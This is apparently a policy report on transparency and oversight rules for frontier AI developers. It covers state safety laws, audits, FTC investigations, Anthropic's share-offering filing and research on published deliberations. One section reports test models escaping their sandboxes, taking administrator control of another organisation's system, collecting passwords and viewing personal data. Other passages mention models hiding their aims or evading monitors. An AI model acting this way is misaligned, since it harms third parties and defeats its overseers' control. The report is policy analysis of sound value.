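From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports, truthful statements and redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far only invited such scrutiny. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company published. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

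The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, and describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for the rules have enough power to carry them out. Because the framework covers decisions about extensive internal use, an auditor could ask for evidence that somebody reviewed the risks before staff began using a model. A good auditor would probably want to read the review and talk to the people who signed it. But the law does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or read their messages, so a company might argue that a signed checklist was enough.

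Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself, under the same trade-secret and security tests that apply to its other documents. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally, but the law does not specify how.

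Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays its auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which is both a contractor and a major customer of Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI auditing to move away from direct payment of auditors by the companies they audit, which Illinois has kept.

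### Three months of internal use

Suppose a company covered by all four regimes finishes training a powerful model in January 2028. Its researchers use the model from 1 February to 30 April to write code and design experiments for a successor. The company then retires the model without giving anyone outside the company access to it.

| When | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
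| 1 February | Nobody outside | The public can already read the company's general rules for internal use, but no law requires it to announce this model |
| Around the end of April | State offices in California, New York and Illinois | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Within 72 hours or 15 days, if there is a critical safety incident | The same offices | The date, a short description, and whether internal use was involved |
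| After the next yearly audit | The auditor, then the public | Whether the company substantially followed its framework, with redactions |
| When the company next sells a model in Europe | The AI Office | Possibly, that an internal model helped to build it |

The state offices would be the first to find out, possibly only after the company had stopped using the model. The timing depends on when the company's quarterly summary is due, and the company can propose a different reasonable schedule. New York's office must agree to the new schedule, while California's only has to receive it in writing. The summary must cover risk assessments, but the laws do not require companies to list their internal models, describe what each one does or name the people who approved it.

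New York's RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so the state might learn nothing about a model that researchers in San Francisco ran on servers in Texas. The act would probably apply if even one team used the model from an office in Manhattan.

European law is the least certain. A recital in the AI Act, which guides how courts read the Act, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This would clearly exempt a model that only sorted the company's invoices, but a model that designs next year's commercial product is a much harder case. A company that signed the Code promised to consider the models it uses internally when it writes its framework, and to use them only if the risks are acceptable,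 but its detailed report is due when it sells a model. The AI Office would therefore most likely learn about the internal model from the report on its successor, if the company thought it relevant to how the successor was developed.

The states also define a critical safety incident narrowly, which makes an incident report less likely. The definition requires a death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, because nobody was hurt and there was little sign that the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI's staff. European reporting deadlines cover more kinds of event. BCLP mentions five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

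In the most likely case, where nothing goes badly wrong, the public would learn nothing about the model during the three months. Its first clue might be a sentence in an audit report a year later, and the company could redact that sentence if it revealed a trade secret. Stix and colleagues worried about a similar situation in 2025, though a few state officials would now know something about the risk.

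### What companies have filed, and how their frameworks score

California has the only state law that companies have had to follow so far. Outsiders can read the frameworks and release reports published under it, but they can't count the incident reports or the summaries on internal use, because California exempts both from its public-records law. From 2027, the state must produce an anonymized, aggregated report on incidents each year. A penalty would be easier to notice because the attorney general has to seek it in court.

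New York is still preparing to enforce its AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Its new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened registration on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, companies must register by 1 January, but the first audit is more than a year away.

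The companies' frameworks are a better guide to what the laws can achieve, because a company can only break a commitment it has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

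The median score on governance was 20%. A company that copied the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 75%, the largest such gap in the study. The low scores are hard to excuse if, as the researchers suggest, good governance is easier to borrow from other industries than methods of measuring AI risk, which hardly exist yet.

The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. A reader would probably not learn from such a framework who could have stopped the GPT-4o update, or OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests on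 7 July.

The study measures what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. The scoring is subjective and uses a standard that SaferAI helped develop. The study came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved the frameworks. Repeating it would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### A proposed list for internal models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of the risks from internal use but don't specify what the summaries should contain. In a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures to fill this gap. The disclosures cover models that companies use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. These include models that the public can also use, because a company may give its own copy wider permissions.

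The paper picks out four disclosures that offer a lot of benefit for little cost or risk.

| Proposed disclosure | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned responses | The public framework covers critical safety incidents, but need not cover lesser problems | The AI Office gets a description of safeguards, including monitoring, for models on sale |
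| How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | Not required | The AI Office gets a high-level description of how more advanced models may differ |
| What safeguards internal models have | The public framework gives the general approach | Covered in detail only for models on sale |
| What share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how | Not required | Not required |

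The last one would be especially useful. If AI writes most of a company's training code and people check only a small part of it, a mistake or a deliberate flaw could pass into the next model. Competitors would learn little from a percentage, and outsiders could track it each quarter and ask why if it fell.

The list also includes how long models work without human direction, what staff may not use them for, and roughly how many employees have access. The researchers would like companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to system cards because companies publish cards only when they release something. In the hypothetical case of the retired model, readers of such a public report would have learned by early May that the company had a more capable system and was using it for research.

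Even this list would leave most deliberation private. Its governance items cover rules, access and reviews, but not who approved a model for internal use, what advice they received or whether anyone disagreed. The EU does better here by asking how a company made its decision, and a useful report would combine that question with the list.

### Cost, security and box-ticking

Much of the industry opposed SB 53 or wanted it changed. A California State Assembly analysis listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. Levi and colleagues describe the separate state laws as a patchwork, which could mean that lawyers spend their time reconciling definitions instead of improving safety.

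New York's amendments removed much of that problem. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the state now requires the same frameworks and release reports as California and defines catastrophic risk the same way. Most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit would cost up to $600,000, or about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that would need one. All three states also let a company meet some or all of its duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved one.

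Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to inventory them, but they did not estimate the cost. Staff time may be a bigger burden than money, because safety researchers who write reports for California's government have less time to test models.

The security objection is harder to answer. Details of a monitoring system could help a thief, or help a model avoid detection. Other companies could start to race if they learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. They also distinguish the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour, which it can usually describe safely, from the safeguards meant to catch bad behaviour, which may have weak points.

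The states have largely taken this approach, so the public learns less. The office that receives confidential reports also has to be able to understand them. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. Even expert supervisors can act too slowly, as bank supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then examine the same evidence, but each additional office would increase the risk of a leak.

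Critics might also say that the laws reward paperwork, because each company writes the framework it must then obey, and a lawyer would advise it to promise as little as possible. A company could be penalized for breaking a promise to pause training at a given threshold, but it would be almost impossible to show that it had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues found plenty of these vague promises before any penalty existed. Charnock and colleagues also mention the danger that a company that has to disclose bad findings may stop looking for them.

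There are some defences against this. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. New York's office can write further reporting rules if it thinks they would improve safety and transparency. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their written statements against them. This argument is more convincing for a public framework than for a confidential summary, which rivals, journalists and friends of employees won't be able to read and question.

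The Illinois audit is the most serious attempt to check what companies do, beyond what their documents say, but it tests whether a company follows its own framework, so one with a vague framework will pass easily. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the company doesn't have to adopt them. In Europe, signatories of the Code promise a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could tell a company that its rules are too weak even if the company has followed them all.

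## What US regulators and investors can require a company to tell them

Under the state disclosure laws, the company writes most of what officials read. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can instead demand records that employees wrote for each other. In October 2026 it demanded such records from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic published new information about its safety decisions in the document required for selling shares to the public. The FTC will probably see much more than investors did, but must keep most of it secret.

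### The FTC's demands

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer. News of it came out on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, a person familiar with the inquiry told Axios, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

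On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies have received similar demands, but did not name them. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency also plans to send demands to "third-party AI organizations". If these include evaluators such as METR, the FTC might obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study.

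The FTC can use these demands to get existing documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can negotiate with the agency's staff over how much to hand over, or formally ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A formal request to the commissioners normally becomes public, apart from any confidential parts, so a company that wants to keep an inquiry quiet has a reason to cooperate.

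### From a product claim to an internal decision

The FTC's main power here is to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. Suppose a company advertises that it tests all its models in isolation from the internet. Users can't check this, but FTC investigators could read the company's incident reports and ask the executive who approved the advertisement what they knew about any earlier tests in which a model reached the internet. The claim is about a product, but most of the evidence would be in the company's internal records.

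A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this rule against companies that protected customers' data poorly. To judge whether a safeguard was reasonable, investigators need to know what it would have cost, who asked for it and why managers rejected it.

In an earlier inquiry, the FTC asked OpenAI how it assessed risks before releasing a product. It also asked for a list of the times OpenAI had held back a language model because of safety risks. This was a question about internal decisions, since consumers never use a model that a company holds back. The public knew the questions only because somebody leaked the FTC's demand, which The Washington Post published in July 2023. The FTC had not announced any result by the end of 2025.

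The FTC still needs some connection to consumers. A company could argue that a model used only by its own researchers falls outside the agency's authority, though that would be harder to defend if the model's behaviour contradicted a public promise about safety. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but its settlements can change how a company makes decisions. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, create an independent privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive certify compliance, after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order on users' privacy.

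### What the FTC knows and the public does not

Federal law generally bars the FTC from publishing documents or testimony obtained through these demands unless the company consents, and nobody can get them through a freedom-of-information request. The agency can share them with Congress, and with other law enforcement bodies that promise to keep them confidential. The public might see some of the evidence if the FTC sues, or read a summary of the allegations if the company settles. If the FTC drops the inquiry, the public may learn almost nothing.

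Companies are free to describe a demand themselves. Anthropic told investors that in this demand the FTC wanted material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The FTC had declined to give reporters that information.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a regulator's motives. Anthropic warned in its filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm that warning. The Trump administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in a dispute over military use. A federal district court ruled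 in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

None of this shows that the FTC's inquiry is retaliation, and the agency subpoenaed OpenAI too. Courts can stop an abusive demand. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked one to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But outsiders who can't read the evidence will struggle to tell a fair investigation from a political one.

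### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. The public version came out on 26 October, so SEC staff had a draft almost five months before most investors did. Reuters, which had seen a confidential version, found that the risk section had since grown to about 94 pages.

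According to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), that section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The passages most useful to an outsider describe events that had already happened, and Almazora reports two of them.

Anthropic waited more than a month to begin pre-training, the first main stage of training, on its next frontier base model while it improved its protection against theft of its models and other intellectual property. It warned investors that further pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. Its system card for Mythos did not include this kind of detail about a training decision.

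Four models had also got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with an outside partner, and an error had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model was given an impossible task and kept trying to complete it. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, collected more passwords, changed settings and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to coordinate or evade human oversight. It then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

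A user of Claude could not have learned any of this from the product. In the filing, Anthropic also warned about internal deployment. It wrote that its models increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. It added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at hiding their aims, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

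Readers disagree about how candid the filing was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would look like a normal company. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would otherwise lose to rivals. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, which qualifies Amodei's September essay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public.

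### Who controls Anthropic

Investors also learned who can choose and remove Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

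| Class of share | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the directors the Trust does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
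| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. At the time of the filing, one seat was empty and the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them.

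The trustees can know things that shareholders do not, because they have a right to advance notice of certain important board actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The agreement that governs the Trust was not public in early October, and the Trust did not have to file public reports (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A reader of the filing can therefore tell who could dismiss a director for a reckless decision, but not whether the trustees have ever objected to one.

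Ordinary shareholders have little power over any of this. Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They do have rights over what the company tells them.

### What a company has to disclose, and who pays if it is wrong

Disclosure under US securities law depends largely on whether a fact is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. For example, a 10% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which would probably be material to Anthropic, while a 10% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1 million, which almost certainly would not be. Courts don't use a fixed cut-off, but this difference in size explains why a company might have to disclose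 a costly pause in training but not a low-cost decision to ignore a safety researcher.

Materiality measures harm to investors, and shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, however many other people a disaster hurts. It is therefore a poor measure of the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic warned of.

Buyers can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that it needed to include. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly. This gives the banks a strong reason to question executives before a sale, though the public doesn't see the banks' notes. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, so the possible damages are very large.

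This liability probably encourages companies to disclose incidents. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for saying that security problems might happen when it already knew about one. A company in Anthropic's position would take a similar legal risk if it warned that its models might escape a test without mentioning that four had. But companies also list remote dangers to protect themselves, so a reader can't tell from 94 pages which ones worry the board.

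SEC staff review a filing and ask the company questions, but nobody checks the whole document for accuracy on the public's behalf. The SEC does not vouch for a filing's contents, as noted on the cover of Anthropic's. It normally publishes its letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after it finishes a review. If it follows that practice, readers could find out in mid-December at the earliest whether its staff asked about the pause or the escapes.

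Companies seldom have to disclose internal disagreement in their filings. The most relevant precedent is *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about when an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading. The Court said investors might be misled if a company wrote that it believed its conduct was lawful without disclosing that its lawyers had advised the opposite. But a company would not necessarily have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

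By analogy, a company that told investors it believed a model was safe might have to reveal that its head of safety had formally concluded otherwise. It probably would not have to reveal that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, as some of OpenAI's testers did in April 2025. The law also does not generally require a company to explain who proposed a pause, who opposed it or why it lasted a month.

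### Inspecting the company's records

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where anyone who owns even one share can ask to inspect certain company records. The shareholder must have a proper purpose, and curiosity isn't enough. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence that it may have occurred. A judge can order the company to comply.

After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's shareholders used this right to obtain more than 44,000 documents, including emails to and from directors. They used the documents to argue that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. In 2021 a judge allowed their main claim to go ahead, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

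Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders now normally get formal records, such as minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers that directors received. Emails are much harder to obtain. The formal records would still cover a safety decision that went to Anthropic's board, but not necessarily one that executives made alone in a meeting or on Slack. The company can also require a shareholder to keep the records confidential, so the public may not learn what they contain unless the shareholder sues.

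Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders have two further rights. The company must report to them at least every two years on how well it has served its stated purpose. Shareholders who together own at least $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can also sue if they think directors failed to balance the interests properly. Judges give directors a lot of latitude in these cases, so the report may prove more useful than the right to sue, though Anthropic will write it. Investors who fear that too much caution is losing the company money can use the same rights.

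### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, but two state officials had a say in who controls it. Because OpenAI began as a charity and is incorporated in Delaware, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before restructuring its business in October 2025. Both agreed not to object, subject to several conditions.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair is not a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receive its safety information. The attorneys general get advance notice of important changes to how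 OpenAI is governed.

These conditions are public and are more specific about who can stop a release than most companies' safety frameworks are. But they don't require the committee to publish its minutes or to disclose when it considers stopping a model and decides against it. The attorneys general may ask for this information, and California could seek such records in court now that it has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The conditions may also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to alter the agreement because its structure made it difficult to sell shares to the public.

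### Federal testing before release

The federal government can also learn about a model before customers do. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order ruled out any licensing requirement, but that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

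Testers with early access can find dangerous abilities while a company still has time to add safeguards. But they are examining the product, so the government won't necessarily learn whether the company's staff wanted to delay the release unless it also asks for memos or interviews.

The public knows even less. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Security may justify keeping some test results secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the rules, such as which models qualify and what result would lead officials to ask for a delay. Without the rules, an outsider can't tell whether a company held a model back because of objections from its own safety staff or from the government. American freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold many discussions that precede a decision, so the government's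 reasons for stopping a release may be as hard to obtain as the company's.

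## Publishing deliberations: the Federal Reserve's transcripts and the arguments for AI companies

The Federal Reserve is unusually open about how it reaches decisions. It publishes nearly complete transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. It began doing so after most participants learned in 1993, to their surprise, that the Fed had kept transcripts of earlier meetings. Economists have used that surprise to study how publicity changes debate, and their results are the best evidence on what might happen if AI companies published their deliberations.

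### How the transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when every seat is full: seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) explains that the staff did record over old tapes, but first typed out almost everything on them and kept a copy.

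In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, pressed the Fed to be more open. Most Fed policymakers learned about the archive of transcripts that October, many of them during a conference call on the 15th. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, was at first evasive when the House Banking Committee asked about it. He told the committee that policymakers needed to try out half-formed ideas, and feared that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

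This was a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unconnected with their behaviour. The Fed's decision to open its records did not depend on how well its debates were going. Researchers almost never get to see records like the old transcripts, whose speakers thought nobody outside would ever read their words. The experiment was imperfect because four members had found out about the archive earlier in 1993, and because the economy and the committee's membership changed in the following years.

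### What happened to dissent

Committee members disagreed more often than their official votes show. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member supported Greenspan's proposals. By her corrected figures, 11.8% of voting members spoke against his proposed interest rate, and about 19% spoke against the committee's proposed leaning towards a future rise or cut, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote spoke against the rate more often, at 19.3%.

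Meade suggests several reasons for the gap. Members may have thought a small disagreement wasn't worth a formal dissent, or that many dissents would weaken the Fed. They may also have wanted to support the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress. Members of an AI company's safety committee could have similar reasons not to dissent, so a published unanimous vote wouldn't show that every member agreed with the decision.

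Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of this kind from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They compared how often members voiced dissent before and after learning that the public would read their words. They found that members became more reluctant to dissent, both on the interest rate and on the leaning for future policy.

Their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of publicity from that of everything else that changed after 1993. For example, members might have agreed more because the economy was easier to interpret. Hansen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing members with each other. A change in the economy would affect both newcomers and veterans, but publicity should affect newcomers more because they still have reputations to build, while veterans' reputations are mostly settled.

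Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members who were serving in late 1993, over the four years before and after the change. They counted the words, questions and numbers in each member's remarks, and used software to sort the remarks by topic. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members described the state of the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, which left less room for preparation.

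The table's last column shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. All changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Change across the 19 members | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used when describing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Words spoken about policy | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate remarks about policy | −16% | −34% |
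| Questions about policy | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers used when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Greenspan was partly right. The policy discussion became more scripted, with longer speeches and less back and forth, and newcomers withdrew from it most. They also became a little less likely to disagree with him. But newcomers also seem to have prepared more thoroughly. Relative to the veterans, they brought more data to the discussion of the economy than before and raised a wider range of topics.

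To weigh these effects against each other, the researchers measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others discussed later. By that measure, newcomers became more influential even though they spoke up less often. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. This suggests that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but it does not prove that the Fed set better interest rates, because influential remarks can be wrong.

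The evidence on dissent is also weaker than the evidence on preparation. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who had disagreed, the result for newcomers was in the same direction but not statistically significant. They also tested for similar effects as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already changing for some other reason.

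*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate whether members gave better advice. It mathematically models how members weigh private information, policy preferences and reputation, using deliberations from 1970 to 2008. It too finds less dissent on average after the change. But it estimates that members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, mainly because they held back their usual bias towards higher or lower rates in order to look competent and impartial.

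In these estimates, publicity helped during recessions and did harm during booms. The overall benefit depends on treating mistakes in both directions as equally bad. That may be reasonable for interest rates, but it would be odd for an AI company, where releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one.

### When publicity makes an adviser conform

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) offers a theory of when publicity makes advice worse. In its model, an adviser wants to look able, and observers may see the advice, its consequences or both. Prat concludes that letting observers see the consequences encourages honesty, but letting them see the advice can lead the adviser to ignore useful private information and say what an able person would be expected to say.

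The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks a safety adviser whether a new model is safe to release. Everyone knows that 70% of such models are safe. Half of all advisers are able and always right, and the other half guess. Nobody, including the adviser, knows which kind this adviser is.

In 1,000 such cases, 300 would involve a dangerous model. The able advisers and half of the guessers would conclude "unsafe" in those cases, giving 225 correct warnings. In the 700 cases with a safe model, only guessers would get it wrong, giving 175 false alarms. An adviser who privately concludes "unsafe" is therefore right in 225 cases out of 400, or 56% of the time, so an honest adviser would warn the company.

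Now suppose that observers can read the advice but never learn whether the model was dangerous. Of the 400 advisers who would honestly warn, 150 are able, so observers would put the probability that an adviser who warns is able at 0.375. Of the 600 who would honestly answer "safe", 350 are able, which makes the probability 0.583 for an adviser who gives that answer, so an adviser who has found a danger looks better by hiding it.

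If observers later learn the truth as well, they can judge whether the adviser was right. An adviser who turns out to be wrong must have been guessing and gets a reputation of zero. One who turns out to be right gets 0.667, because 500 of the 750 correct advisers are able. The honest warning has a 56% chance of being right, so it gives the adviser an average reputation of 0.375. Saying "safe" has only a 44% chance of being right, so the average is 0.292.

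| What observers see | Reputation for an honest warning | Reputation for saying "safe" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the advice nor the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The advice only | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| The advice and the outcome | 0.375 | 0.292 |

Conformity would harm the public. A company that followed honest advice would release 75 of the 300 dangerous models and hold back 175 safe ones. If every adviser said "safe", the company would release all 300 dangerous models.

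With these numbers, honesty is better for the adviser's reputation only if observers have at least a 71% chance of learning whether the model was dangerous. That is hard to reach for AI, because if a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a year without one shows very little about whether the adviser who worried was right. Prat's own example is a health system reform, whose provisions the public can read immediately but whose effects take years to appear.

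The calculation assumes that the adviser cares only about reputation and isn't paid according to results, and that observers take advice as sincere. If observers realised that every adviser was saying "safe", they would learn nothing from the word, and an adviser who said it would keep a reputation of 0.5. Whether an adviser gave a warning would then depend on how observers judged those who did. If they assumed that only a guesser would warn, every adviser would go on saying "safe".

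Conformity can also work against release. Prat gives an abstract example in which an able adviser always recognises one situation but can only guess in the other. Suppose that dangerous and safe models are equally common, and that able testers never miss a dangerous model but are no better than anyone else at confirming that a model is safe. "Unsafe" then becomes the impressive answer, and every tester has a reason to give it, even if the truth will come out, so the advice is right half the time. If observers could see whether a tester had been right but not which answer the tester gave, honest advice would be right 62.5% of the time. A company whose staff admire people who find dangers might therefore get too many warnings.

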